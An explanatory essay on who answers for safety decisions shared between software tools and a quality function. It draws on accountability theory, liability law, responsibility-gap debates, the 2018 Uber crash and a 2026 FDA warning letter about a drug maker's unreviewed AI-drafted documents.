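# Who answers for a safety decision shared between a software tool and the quality function

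## What is shared between the tool and the quality function

In regulated industries, one department makes a product, such as a drug batch or an aircraft part, and a separate group, the quality function, decides whether it is safe to use. Approving it is a safety decision because a wrong approval could injure people. Software tools, from simple dose calculators to AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision), now supply much of the evidence for these decisions. When a wrong approval harms someone, it can be hard to tell who must answer for it, because the people who built the software and the person who signed the approval both contributed to it.

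Suppose a factory makes 10,000 brake parts. A camera photographs each one, and an image-inspection program bought from an outside supplier marks the parts it classes as defective. Workers pull those out. A quality engineer looks over the marked parts, reads the program's summary and signs a form that releases the rest of the lot to a car maker. Months later, a cracked part that the program had not marked fails on the road, and a driver is badly hurt.

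Responsibility here covers four separate matters: task responsibility, authority, accountability and liability. Task responsibility is the assignment to do a piece of work, and it is easy to reassign. The program did the check, but the factory may once have given this work to inspectors and could give it to a contractor tomorrow. The engineer had the authority to decide, since the lot could not leave without her signature and the program's marks were only evidence for her to weigh. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. People who want an explanation will go to the engineer and the company. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm, or to take punishment for it, with or without fault. The driver's claim will most likely go to the company that made the part, and the money may well come from its insurer,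 which had no part in the decision and doesn't have to explain it. The engineer may have to explain her decision for weeks without ever paying anything.

Not all writers separate responsibility from accountability this way. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024), an overview of the field, treats responsibility, in the sense of duties fixed in advance, as part of accountability. Several languages, including French, German and Japanese, do not have separate words for the two. The distinction is useful because a task can clearly pass to a program, but people disagree about whether the duty to explain can pass with it.

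### Owing an account

Most of this literature uses a definition of accountability from Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which can be a superior, a court, an audit office or even a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

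Some scholars leave out that last element and hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens includes consequences because without them the actor is merely handing over information. He requires only that consequences be possible, so a forum that never punishes anyone can still hold people to account. He avoids the word "sanctions" because an ombudsman often has no power to punish and yet gets results, and because a forum may approve of what it hears.

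For the brake parts, the definition excludes some things that look like accountability. Publishing the factory's defect rates on a website is transparency, but it gives no particular person the right to question the engineer. A manager's power to stop the line is control, whereas accountability comes after the act. Bovens adds that accountability also affects conduct beforehand, because people who expect questions adjust what they do.

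Bovens wrote about European public bodies, and later writers applied his scheme to software. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), on machine learning, argues that people who have been harmed, or their representatives, deserve a place in the forum. The injured driver has no such place by default. She has no contract with the factory, and she will not see the release form unless a court or regulator obtains it.

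A forum that wants an account faces what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, where an outsider can rarely tell who contributed what. He lists four ways to deal with it. The forum can treat the organisation as a single actor, call the person at the top to account, hold any member answerable for the whole, or judge each individual by his or her own contribution. He thinks the last is morally the most adequate for assigning blame, but it is the only one that requires the forum to work out who contributed what. The inspection program makes this harder because some of the contributors now work for another company, the tool maker.

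Only a person or a company can be held liable, whether the claim is in negligence or under strict liability. Negligence depends on whether someone was careless. Under strict liability, as Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains, the injured person needs to show only that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, pointed out in a 2025 discussion paper that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute one. Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025) reports that the Commission raised changing this as a "potentially radical option" but did not propose it. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, also starts from the premise that AI has no legal personality,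 according to Mondaq's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Consults On Draft Legal Statement On Liability*.

### The quality function and its signature

The quality function consists of the people in an organisation who have authority, independent of production, to approve or reject work. *Responsibilities of quality control unit*, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), requires every drug manufacturer to have a unit that can approve or reject components, packaging, labelling and finished products, including products that another company makes for it under contract. The unit also reviews production records for errors, and approves or rejects any procedure that affects the drug's quality. A parallel rule for medical gases, the eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality unit*, uses the shorter name "quality unit", which is now common in the industry.

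Companies keep the quality function apart from production to avoid a conflict of interest. A production manager answers for output and delivery dates, and every rejected lot counts against her. If she also decided on release, she would be weighing a doubtful crack against her own late shipment. So the decision goes to people whose results do not suffer when they refuse a lot. Separation also helps because whoever set up a process tends to share the assumptions that made it go wrong, and a second person may not. The independence is only partial, since quality staff are paid by the same company and know what a rejected lot costs it.

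An inspection program can weaken the separation between production and quality without anyone intending it. It typically has a setting for how suspicious a mark must look to count as a defect. A strict setting rejects sound parts, which costs the production department money, and a loose one lets cracked parts through. If production chooses the setting, it has taken part in the release decision, even if someone else signs the form.

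The sign-off is the recorded approval by which a named person accepts a decision as their own. For electronic records that fall under US food and drug rules, the eCFR's *Signature manifestations* lists what a signature must show: the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. The meaning is required because a name alone could stand for any of these. Some companies leave this unclear. One manufacturer wrote to BioPharm International, a trade journal, about an auditor's objection that its documents often listed up to ten reviewers by name and title without describing what each had reviewed.

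The list leaves out details that matter once software does the checking. A complete signature records who approved the lot, when, and in what capacity, but not what the engineer looked at, how long she took or whether the crack was visible on her screen. *Accountability Capture* (2025), which follows Bovens, holds that records support accountability when they help someone give an account to a forum. By that standard, a signature alone identifies the person to question but supplies little of the account that person would have to give. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), a study of software development with AI agents, finds a related limit in stored work records, which show the actor's side of the relationship but not the forum.

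### How the work divides

The factory could have divided the work between the program and the engineer in several ways, and each would give her a different view of the parts. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) describes a spectrum from AI-assisted decisions to systems that decide and act under human oversight.

In the mildest form of sharing, the engineer inspects the parts, the tool drafts an inspection report from her measurements, and she corrects and signs it. Because she has seen the evidence herself, she can catch a false statement in the draft, although a missing one is easier to overlook.

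In some arrangements, the tool proposes a verdict on each part and a reviewer confirms or overrides it. In principle the reviewer can catch every wrong verdict, but whether she does depends on how many verdicts she receives in a day and on automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself.

The brake factory uses a third arrangement, in which the tool screens the parts. The engineer examines only the parts it marks, and nobody looks at the others, but her signature covers the whole lot. If the tool marks a sound part, she can correct the mistake, but if it makes the dangerous mistake of passing a cracked one, no later step brings the part back to her.

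The tool can also decide alone. It releases any lot in which the share of marked parts stays below a limit, and no engineer signs for the individual lot. A person still decides, but earlier, by approving the tool, its setting and its limit based on earlier tests.

A company can move along this range without choosing to. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a reviewer who approved 300 of an AI agent's proposals a day. Formally, the agent recommended and the reviewer decided. An eight-hour day without breaks leaves just over a minute and a half per proposal, and whether the reviewer was actually deciding depends on how much there was to read.

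### Where a gap opens

An accountability gap exists when no single person both has to account for a wrong decision and could have prevented it. This is a more practical notion than philosophers' "responsibility gap", which concerns machines whose behaviour their operators cannot fully predict.

A gap can arise when each side assumes the other checked. Suppose the camera photographs only the outer face of each part. The supplier's manual leaves the inner face to the customer, and the supplier's staff assume somebody at the factory inspects it by hand. The engineer reads "inspection complete" in the summary and thinks it covers both faces. Each side did its own task, and the missing check belonged to neither. The ten reviewers with undefined duties could produce the same result without software. If the engineer could have learned the truth by opening the manual, this is an ordinary lapse, and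 she must explain it. It becomes a gap when the relevant knowledge is spread among people who never meet. Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI*, a summary of the Taskforce's final statement, suggests that this is common with AI: no one in the supply chain sees all of it, since the provider knows little about how customers will deploy the system and the deployer knows little about how people will use it.

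Another gap appears when the signer must account for an error she could not have found. The program had not marked the cracked part, and even a very accurate program will miss a few cracked parts in a lot of 10,000. To find the crack, the engineer would have had to inspect the lot by hand, which is the work the factory bought the program to avoid. The researcher Madeleine Elish called this position the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash, because the human nearest to a system absorbs the blame for a failure that he or she had little power to prevent. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse blamed for not catching a chatbot's recommendation of medicines that should not be combined.

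In the theory, the human has no chance to intervene, but its best-known real case does not fit that exactly. In 2018 an Uber automated test car struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The automated system had failed to recognise her, and prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. But federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, so she had some chance of preventing the death. People in real cases often have a weak chance to intervene, and the law has not settled how to treat them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that no court has yet divided responsibility between the party on whose behalf an AI agent acts and the human who reviews its output.

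The tool's supplier may also have caused the error and owe the injured person nothing. Suppose an update from the supplier made the program worse at finding hairline cracks. The supplier's staff were then the people best placed to prevent the accident. The driver has no contract with the supplier, but the brake company does. According to Enyo Law's summary, contracts are expected to remain the main way of dividing liability in an AI supply chain, so the supplier may have capped what it owes the brake company. The driver could sue in negligence. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the Taskforce's view that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for downstream harm that nobody could foresee. That would help the developer of a general model used in the inspection program more than it would help the supplier, who could hardly call a cracked brake part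 unforeseeable.

Under strict liability, the driver does not have to prove carelessness, but in Great Britain strict liability mostly does not cover software. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers "any goods or electricity", which excludes many digital systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *Law Commission Proposes Major Reform Of Product Liability Law* (2026). In October 2026 the Law Commission opened a consultation on extending the Act to software and AI systems, and its project page, *Product liability*, lists a final report for late 2027. The European Union has already made this change in its *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which counts software as a product and treats its developer as a manufacturer. The new rules apply to products entering the market from 9 December 2026, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

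Even so, these rules fit the brake case poorly. The cracked part is a defective product, so the driver has a claim against the company that made it. It is much less clear that she could also claim against the supplier of a program that never left the factory and never formed part of the brake. Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so the brake company would have to rely on its contract with the supplier to recover its own losses.

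Strict liability can also settle compensation without an explanation of the failure, because the claimant does not have to show what anyone did wrong. The EU rules partly make up for this. According to Legal 500, courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence and presume its product was defective if it refuses. A tool maker covered by the directive would therefore have to disclose its test records or begin its defence by rebutting that presumption.

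## Why accountability is said to stay with people, and the objections

After the brake accident, investigators will question the engineer, her employer and perhaps the supplier, and nobody will expect an explanation from the inspection program. Most writers on the subject think this is unavoidable. They hold that a company can give a task to a tool but keeps the duty to answer for the result. Many of them conclude from this that a person must also make the decision, but that is a separate claim and needs its own reasons.

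### The IBM slide

The best-known version of the argument is a presentation slide that people attribute to IBM and usually date to 1979. Its first line is "A computer can never be held accountable", and its second is the conclusion that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. People share the slide widely in debates about AI.

In *A computer can never be held accountable*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) collected what people know about the slide's origin. As far as he could tell, the slide first appeared online in February 2017, when a Twitter user posted an image of it and said it came from an internal IBM training. The same user later wrote that a flood in 2019 had destroyed the original. Jonty Wareing, who also tried to trace the slide, wrote to IBM's corporate archives, where an archivist searched several times and found nothing, although branch offices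 apparently often produced material that never reached the archives. IBM's own website has since quoted the line as coming from a 1979 training manual, but whoever wrote that page may have taken the date from the internet. The slide may well be genuine, but the evidence for its date is one person's account, and nothing shows that IBM ever treated it as a rule.

The slide's conclusion depends on an unstated assumption that whoever makes a decision must also answer for it, and ordinary practice contradicts that. A boiler's safety valve opens when the pressure passes a set value, without anyone deciding at that moment to open it. If the valve sticks and the boiler bursts, investigators can still question the engineer who chose the valve, the inspector who passed it and the manager who postponed its test. Companies likewise answer for decisions their employees made, and a hospital director may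 have to explain an operation she knew nothing about.

So a person can be accountable for a decision she did not make, provided she did something earlier that bears on it, such as choosing the device, testing it or setting its limits. The valve is an easy case because its engineer can state exactly when it should open, and nobody can do that for a program that learned to recognise cracks from photographs. Even so, the fact that a person must answer for each lot does not show that a person must decide about it. Writers on accountability offer four arguments that might show a person must decide.

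### Reasons and sanctions

The most direct argument for keeping accountability with people is that a tool cannot justify itself to a forum, in Bovens's sense, or suffer consequences.

A program that scores photographs outputs a score without reasons. A language model can write a paragraph that reads like a reason, but the paragraph need not describe what produced the output. In the comments on a blog post by Andy Masley, who criticises the IBM slide, one reader compared this with a driver who has run over a cat, and said the driver's memory may be partly reconstructed but rests on actual thoughts. Another reader answered that engineers can get a better account from a self-driving car, because they can look up the probability that the software assigned to the cat in its stored data and replay the scene.

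Engineers can use stored data of that kind to explain a good deal, but a forum will also want a justification, which they cannot get from a log. The log might show that the brake program gave the cracked part a defect score just under the limit. Whoever set that limit would have to answer whether it was acceptable.

Masley thinks people who repeat the slide mean that nobody can punish a computer socially. His own objection is that punishment is only a clumsy means to better behaviour, whereas developers can change a program's behaviour directly. He adds that changing a person's behaviour by brain surgery would probably work better than punishment, and that people would rightly find such surgery evil, yet they do the equivalent to computers all the time.

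Masley's readers objected that punishment works partly by warning other managers, and that programs don't respond to such warnings. They also objected that a company corrects its software only if it wants to. Outsiders can see when a firm dismisses a manager who discriminated in hiring, but they can't easily check its statement that it has corrected its hiring program. Masley accepts that the people in charge of a self-driving car are responsible, rather than the car itself, so he and his critics disagree less than it first appears. Retraining the brake program would catch more cracks than punishing the engineer would, but someone has to make the company retrain it and show that the retraining worked.

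This argument shows that a person or a company must answer for the decision, but not that a person must make it. If the engineer signs because the program found few defects, her justification for the release is that the program is reliable, and the evidence for that comes from tests that somebody ran before the lot existed. The same tests would justify releasing the lot without her. Her signature adds to the justification only if she looked at something the program did not.

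### Care taken beforehand

Bovens observed that accountability shapes conduct in advance, so an engineer who expects to explain a release will look harder at a doubtful part. The program applies its settings in the same way whether a missed defect would kill someone or only annoy a customer. On this view, a company that takes the engineer out of the decision loses the care she would have taken.

Experiments give some support to the premise that people take more care when they expect to be questioned, although much depends on what they expect to answer for. The extra care also helps only if it can change the outcome. If the engineer examines the marked parts twice as carefully, she will scrap fewer sound ones, but the cracked part that the program left unmarked will still leave the factory. More care by the person who chose the program's setting, or who decided how many cracked parts to test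 it on, could have done more good.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* similarly defends strict legal liability for whoever is best placed to prevent a harm, on the ground that the prospect of paying leads them to take extraordinary care. The supplier may be better placed than anyone at the factory to prevent harm from hairline cracks.

Fear of blame can also lead people to do work that protects the signer more than the product. A nervous engineer may collect extra signatures or write longer records, and each of ten reviewers may check less carefully, knowing that nine others will too.

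The argument therefore supports making people answerable at the points where their care can change the outcome. The release is one such point if the engineer has inspected the parts and can catch the tool's mistakes. Another comes months earlier, when someone approves the tool. The argument does not require the release to be one of these points.

### The power to stop and repair

When a program begins to pass cracked parts, somebody has to stop shipments, recall the lots already shipped and make the supplier correct the fault. A program can trigger a halt on the production line, but it cannot compel a supplier to act or commit the company to a recall. The company needs people who have the authority to do these things and know that the job is theirs.

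The argument that comes closest to showing that a person should decide is that a person can use information the tool cannot. A 2023 essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog points out that a computer can process only the kinds of data its designers equipped it to receive. Suppose a worker at the brake factory mentions that a furnace ran cold on Tuesday night. The photographs look normal and the program has no input for furnace temperature, but the engineer can hold back every part from that shift. The essay also acknowledges that human discretion can do harm. Its example is a financial adviser who decides on loans and may be prejudiced against some applicants, though a program built on past decisions can easily repeat the same prejudice.

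Most of this requires only the power to stop a release. The engineer could hold back Tuesday's parts without signing for every other lot. A compulsory signature adds a safe default, because a lot stays in the warehouse if she is ill, has doubts, or hasn't got round to signing. If lots ship unless someone objects, the same delay would let them leave.

During the 2003 Iraq war, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down allied aircraft. Their crews worked with the riskier default, in which the computer's solution goes ahead unless a person vetoes it. The operators had formal authority to stop a launch, but according to *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, they had ten seconds to do so, their displays were confusing and often incorrect, and they lacked training in a very complex system.

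When a decision can wait with little harm, as one about a brake lot can wait a week, and relevant facts may arrive from outside the tool, there is good reason to require a person to decide. Decisions will be better that way, and this reason would hold even if no one ever asked the person to account for them. When there is no time to wait, a veto in the last seconds does little, and the authority that matters belongs to whoever can switch the system off or refuse to install it.

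### Blaming the computer

The remaining argument goes back to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 essay *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. She feared that as computers spread, more and more harm would occur that nobody took responsibility for. She used the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of blame, in which a person is to blame for a harm if they caused it by acting faultily, and described four barriers to identifying such a person. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, which she co-wrote in 2022, re-examines these barriers for machine learning, where programs learn from examples.

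One barrier is the problem of many hands, which Bovens also described. In software, several people in a company share the development decisions, separate teams write separate modules, programs depend on other programs, and the fault may lie in the hardware. Machine learning adds the people who assembled the training data and the companies that trained the general models others build on. The brake supplier may have built its program on a model from a firm that the factory has never heard of.

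Another barrier is that developers can describe errors as "bugs", a natural hazard of any large program, which makes them look like nobody's fault. What counts as a fault changes over time. Better debugging tools make errors that were once unavoidable look careless, while machine learning makes more errors look unavoidable, because statistical models always make some. The 2022 paper gives the example of a skin-cancer detector with an accuracy of 94 per cent, whose developers can call any wrong diagnosis one of the expected errors. If critics reject that as an excuse for harm to a particular patient, the developers can call the case a bug, and if critics reject that too, the developers can go back to the error rate. The brake supplier could alternate between the same two excuses. The way to stop this is to ask who chose the error rate and who accepted it.

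The third barrier is blaming the computer itself. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet helps cause the death but has no intentions. She warned that once people find one explanation for an accident, they tend to underestimate what humans contributed. She called the last barrier ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products while their licences disclaim responsibility for what the products do. The 2022 paper adds that some companies refuse independent audits by citing trade secrecy, which leaves a forum without the evidence it would need.

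These barriers lead to the argument that if "the computer did it" were an acceptable excuse, anyone could escape blame by passing a decision through a computer. One of Masley's readers gave the example of a health insurer that wants to refuse more claims. The insurer would struggle to persuade a doctor to help, because the doctor could lose his licence and the conversation would leave a paper trail. It could instead hide the same aim in how it trains a program, and if the scheme were discovered, at worst a director or an engineer would lose a job. Another commenter replied that companies already spread blame this way with everything they sell, and that governments, public opinion and markets still influence them. The first reader was not persuaded, because the program gives companies one more way to spread blame.

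To rule out the excuse, a forum has to refuse to accept the computer's part in a decision as a full explanation, but it can still let the tool decide. A factory that released each lot automatically would answer for it as though a manager had signed. Requiring a human signature may even bring the excuse back in another form. The 2022 paper describes treating "the human user as scapegoat", in which a company blames users for misusing a system whose interface or intended use was unclear. It cites accidents with Tesla's Autopilot driving system.

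### When nobody had enough control

All four arguments assume that somebody can fairly answer. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias denied this for machines that learn. He started from a condition, shared by many theories of responsibility, that it is fair to hold a person responsible only if she had control, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives.

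Matthias argued that an ordinary machine's operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. If it burns a house down during normal use, the user is responsible for the fire, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is, because nobody expects a candle to explode. This arrangement fails for learning machines. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can read as rules, so its makers can only test it and observe its behavior. A machine that keeps learning in use changes after the tests, and because it learns by trial and error, mistakes are part of how it works. Matthias imagined adaptive lifts that make an executive wait half an hour and miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and no operator chose it. Matthias concluded that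 blaming either would be unjust, and that society, which will not give up such machines, faces a responsibility gap.

He considered having a human expert verify each result, but dismissed the idea in a footnote about a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images in places without a senior pathologist. If every such machine came with an expert to check it, he wrote, nobody would need the machine. Elsewhere he gave more fundamental reasons why supervision can fail. A machine may have information that its operator lacks, as in radar-based flight control, or it may handle too many variables too quickly for the operator to follow, as he thought a nuclear plant's control computer would. The brake factory is closer to the lung cancer case, because it bought its program to avoid inspection by hand.

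The objection depends on how much control a person must have before it is fair to hold them responsible. Matthias thought that statistics could not settle this, because even if 97 per cent of lifts run within one per cent of their best performance, errors are still possible. The opposing view is that a person who installs a machine with a known error rate controls the rate, even if she does not control each case, and can answer for it. Perhaps nobody at the brake factory can say why the program missed this particular crack, but somebody can say why the factory accepted a program that misses, for example, one crack in a hundred, and whether anyone considered a second check. Matthias himself allows that a lift maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly describing their dangers. His argument mainly challenges whether it is fair to blame someone for a single unpredictable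 error, and people still have a duty to explain their earlier choices.

The argument also weakens for a tool that stops learning before its users receive it. If the brake program changes only when the supplier sends an update, the factory can test each version before relying on it. The testers still can't read the program's rules and may miss the conditions under which it fails, but they have more control than the owner of a lift that alters itself every week. Almost twenty years after his paper, Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that society would have to confront big technology firms, such as Google and Apple, and wealthy people who can break rules with little consequence to themselves. He seems to be describing a difficulty in making responsible people answer more than a shortage of people to hold responsible.

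Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* divides writers into those who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, those who accept them without much concern and those who think they deserve worry. Daniel Tigard is among the doubters. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), he argues that technology creates no gap because moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can extend to new kinds of technology. The history of accidents gives him some support. Few industrial disasters had a single clear culprit even before computers, yet courts and inquiries still found people to question. But the practice may take a long time to adapt, and its eventual adaptation is little help to an injured driver who finds that the engineer knew nothing, the supplier owes her nothing and the law does not yet cover software.

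John Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, accepts that the gaps exist and welcomes some of them. He starts from the fact that some moral choices are tragic, meaning that every option wrongs someone and no amount of thought will balance the claims perfectly. A doctor with one intensive-care bed and two patients may face such a choice. People cope by pretending the choice was not tragic, passing it to someone else, or making it and living with the burden. Handing it to a machine spares a person that burden, but only if everyone accepts that there may be nobody to blame afterwards.

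Few safety decisions are tragic choices of the kind Danaher describes. The cracked brake part should not have left the factory, and an ideal inspector would have known that. A slightly defective batch of a scarce drug comes closer, because releasing it endangers some patients and withholding it endangers others. Even there, patients could reasonably ask why the company let a program choose, and a person would have to reply. A careless company could also use Danaher's argument to describe an ordinary failure to check as a tragic choice that it had passed to a machine.

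### Blame for the nearest person

Matthias worried that nobody could fairly be held responsible, whereas Madeleine Elish objects that an operator can be blamed too easily. She calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", because blaming them protects the technology and the company behind it.

The 2018 Uber crash in Arizona shows how this can happen even when the operator was at fault. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the car hit her. The software kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian, partly because Uber's developers had not designed it to expect people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, and some months earlier it had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one.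 The board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, and it listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of drivers and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors.

Only the driver was prosecuted. In 2019 a county prosecutor decided there was no basis for charging Uber, which had already settled with Herzberg's family. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. She had neglected a real duty, so she was not an innocent scapegoat. But Uber had designed a job in which one person spent hours watching a car that mostly drove itself. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a survey of research on people who work with AI, describes the likely result. When organisations reduce people to passive "button-clicking" monitors for efficiency, the monitors grow complacent and lose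 track of what is happening. In Panama, too, a court convicted people who worked close to the machine, finding hospital physicists guilty after a planning program had given wrong radiation doses.

*Unsafe at any AUC* describes the same tendency in AI safety work. It argues that many current methods push the control of risk down to operators and users, and so "launder" responsibility to front-line developers and consumers. It argues for designs that remove a hazard over designs that rely on somebody to watch for it. According to the paper, nobody had explained to Boeing 737 MAX-8 pilots the key differences between a new subsystem and an earlier military version, and several fatal accidents followed.

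Defenders of human accountability can accept all of this. A forum that judges each person by her own contribution, as Bovens recommended, would have questioned Uber's managers as closely as the driver. The safety board did roughly that. Elish's objection is a much stronger argument against the claim that a person must make the final decision. If that person lacks the time, information or training to refuse, her decision prevents nothing, and her name on the form makes it easy for investigators to look no further. A rule that requires a human decision must also require that the person have all three, or it will mostly determine who gets blamed.

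### Whether a tool could answer as a company does

People routinely hold companies responsible, even though companies have no bodies or feelings and cannot go to prison. The philosopher Christian List builds on this in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He and Philip Pettit had earlier argued that an organised group can be a responsible agent if it faces morally significant choices, can understand and judge the options, and controls what it does. List tentatively suggests that an artificial system might one day meet similar conditions and so bear responsibility itself. If he is right, human beings are not the only ones who can answer for a decision, because organisations already can.

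A company, though, can answer for a decision because the people in it keep its records, speak for it at hearings and change its procedures, and because it has money to lose. The brake program has no such people and no money. List does not claim that present systems qualify. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if their makers have built them to act as moral agents, or if some arrangement transfers liability to another party. Under the second condition, a person or a company is still liable.

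The law could also hold machines responsible without settling what they really are. *From coder to creator* (Matthias, 2009), a later paper than the one on the gap, proposes five criteria for a purely legal responsibility of machines, designed to avoid the mind-body problem. This might help to compensate victims if the machine were insured. If it had no insurance or assets, the arrangement would suit the companies that Nissenbaum worried about. The brake company could assign the release decision to a program with legal personality, blame the program for any failure and replace it.

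Another objection, made in a paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, is that even the developers of an AI system are not a responsible group. According to the paper, designers, engineers, data scientists and managers have no moral connection with one another, only a shared involvement with a machine, which is too little to make them a single legal person. This is plausible for scattered contributors, such as the brake supplier, the firm behind its general model and the people who labelled its photographs. It matters less within one company, which has chosen to act as a single person and which the law already treats as one.

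Even a program that met all of List's conditions would not replace the people who now answer for the decision. The factory would still have chosen the program and set its limit, and the supplier would still have trained it. Investigators would have one more party to question about the cracked part, and they would need someone at the factory with the authority to stop the next lot.

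## Drug manufacturing: the quality unit and the 2026 warning letter over AI agents

In a US drug factory, the quality unit has the authority to stop the next lot, and federal rules define what it decides. On 2 April 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces those rules, sent a warning letter to a Michigan company that had used AI agents to write its manufacturing documents and had not reviewed them. The owner had explained one violation by saying the AI agent never told her about the requirement, but FDA did not accept the explanation.

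### What the quality unit decides

Paragraph (a) of 21 CFR 211.22 (eCFR) gives the quality unit the power to approve or reject drugs and their ingredients, and to make sure that any errors in the production records have been fully investigated. Paragraph (b) requires that the unit have adequate laboratories for its tests. Paragraph (c) gives it power over procedures and specifications, and paragraph (d) requires the company to put the unit's duties and procedures in writing and follow them.

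The quality unit's authority and laboratories matter as much as its responsibility. Elish objected to making people answer for results they had little power to prevent. A drug quality unit can test a batch and refuse it, so the rule provides much of what makes it fair to question the unit afterwards. But the rule does not guarantee that the unit's staff know enough, and the Michigan company's main problem was a lack of knowledge.

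Paragraph (c) adds a decision made well before any batch is released. A specification sets the limits a drug must meet, such as how much of the active ingredient each tablet may contain. The master production record is the approved recipe, and workers fill in a fresh copy of it for every batch. A mistake in the master, unlike one in a single copy, affects every batch that follows, and reviewers may not find it later because they compare each batch with the same faulty master.

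Under the eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review*, the quality unit must also review and approve all production and control records before a batch is released. If a batch fails its specification or the records contain an unexplained discrepancy, the company must investigate, even if the batch has already shipped, and must extend the investigation to other batches that the same fault may have affected.

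### Checking what a computer produces

A separate rule, the eCFR's *§ 211.68 Automatic, mechanical, and electronic equipment*, dates from 1978 and lets companies use computers in making drugs if the equipment works satisfactorily and staff check it routinely under a written program. Only authorised staff may change master records held on a computer. Companies must also check the data going into and out of the system, and how much they must check depends on how complex and reliable the system is.

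Drug companies soon asked FDA to drop these checks for validated systems, those already tested and shown to work as intended. FDA refused and explained why in a 1982 policy guide, reissued as *CPG Sec. 425.400 Computerized Drug Processing; Input/Output Checking* (1987). It had found that errors still occurred in validated systems through faulty input, faulty programming or equipment failure, and above all through the people using them. Companies had already recalled several products because they had checked too little. But FDA also wrote that companies need not check everything, and that a program that rejects implausible entries could reduce manual checking. FDA was stricter than the aviation authorities, which accept evidence gathered beforehand in place of checks on some tools' output.

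In 2008 FDA relaxed the rule in one respect. Some steps in drug making, such as weighing out ingredients, require one person to do the work and another to check it. Under a new paragraph (c), automated equipment can replace the person doing the work if one person checks that the equipment worked properly. According to the trade publication R&D World, commenters asked FDA to extend the change to laboratory records, and FDA declined.

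The brake factory's arrangement, where nobody looks at the parts the camera leaves unmarked, would be hard to judge under this rule. The factory could argue that a reliable program needs only occasional spot checks. An inspector could ask what evidence the factory had that the program was reliable, and how the factory would notice if the program got worse.

### The letter to Purolea

Purolea Cosmetics Lab, in Livonia, Michigan, made homeopathic products, some of which it sold for shingles and genital herpes. FDA inspected the company in late October 2025. According to FDA's published warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the company told inspectors that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. The agents had produced its drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records.

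The inspectors also found that the company had distributed drugs without process validation, which means showing before sales begin that a manufacturing process reliably yields a product that meets its specification. Validation is needed because a company can test only a small sample of each batch and has to infer the quality of the rest from the process. When the inspectors raised this, the owner said she had not known the law required validation, because the AI agent had never told her. FDA's one-sentence summary is the only public record of her answer.

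FDA found that the company violated section 211.22(c) by not reviewing the AI agents' documents to make sure they were accurate and complied with the manufacturing rules. It did not object to the agents drafting the documents, and the violation would have been the same if a temporary worker had written them. FDA also gave the missing validation as an example of "overreliance on artificial intelligence" under section 211.100, which covers production and process controls.

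FDA cited section 211.22(c), which requires the quality unit to approve or reject every procedure and specification that affects the drug, whoever or whatever drafted it and however reliable the drafter. A company therefore could not defend itself by proving that its agent is nearly always right. FDA could have treated the documents as computer output under section 211.68 and asked how much checking the agents' reliability justified, but the letter does not cite that section.

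Purolea had already stopped production by the time FDA wrote. If it starts again and uses AI for this kind of work, the letter requires "an authorized human representative" of the quality unit to review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. FDA added the word "human", which does not appear in section 211.22. The definitions in the same regulations describe the quality control unit as any person or organisational element that the firm designates. The people who wrote those rules in the 1970s had no reason to exclude software. A company that wanted to name an AI agent as its quality unit could once have pointed out that the regulations did not specify a human, but it would now have to explain why FDA should treat it differently from Purolea.

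A warning letter gives FDA's view of one company's violations and does not bind other companies as a regulation would. It is also unclear how broadly FDA means the condition to apply. Read literally, "any output" in manufacturing work would include every result from a camera that inspects tablets, and no quality unit could clear those one by one. FDA's examples were procedures and specifications, which the unit already had to approve. A reading limited to documents like these fits better with section 211.68.

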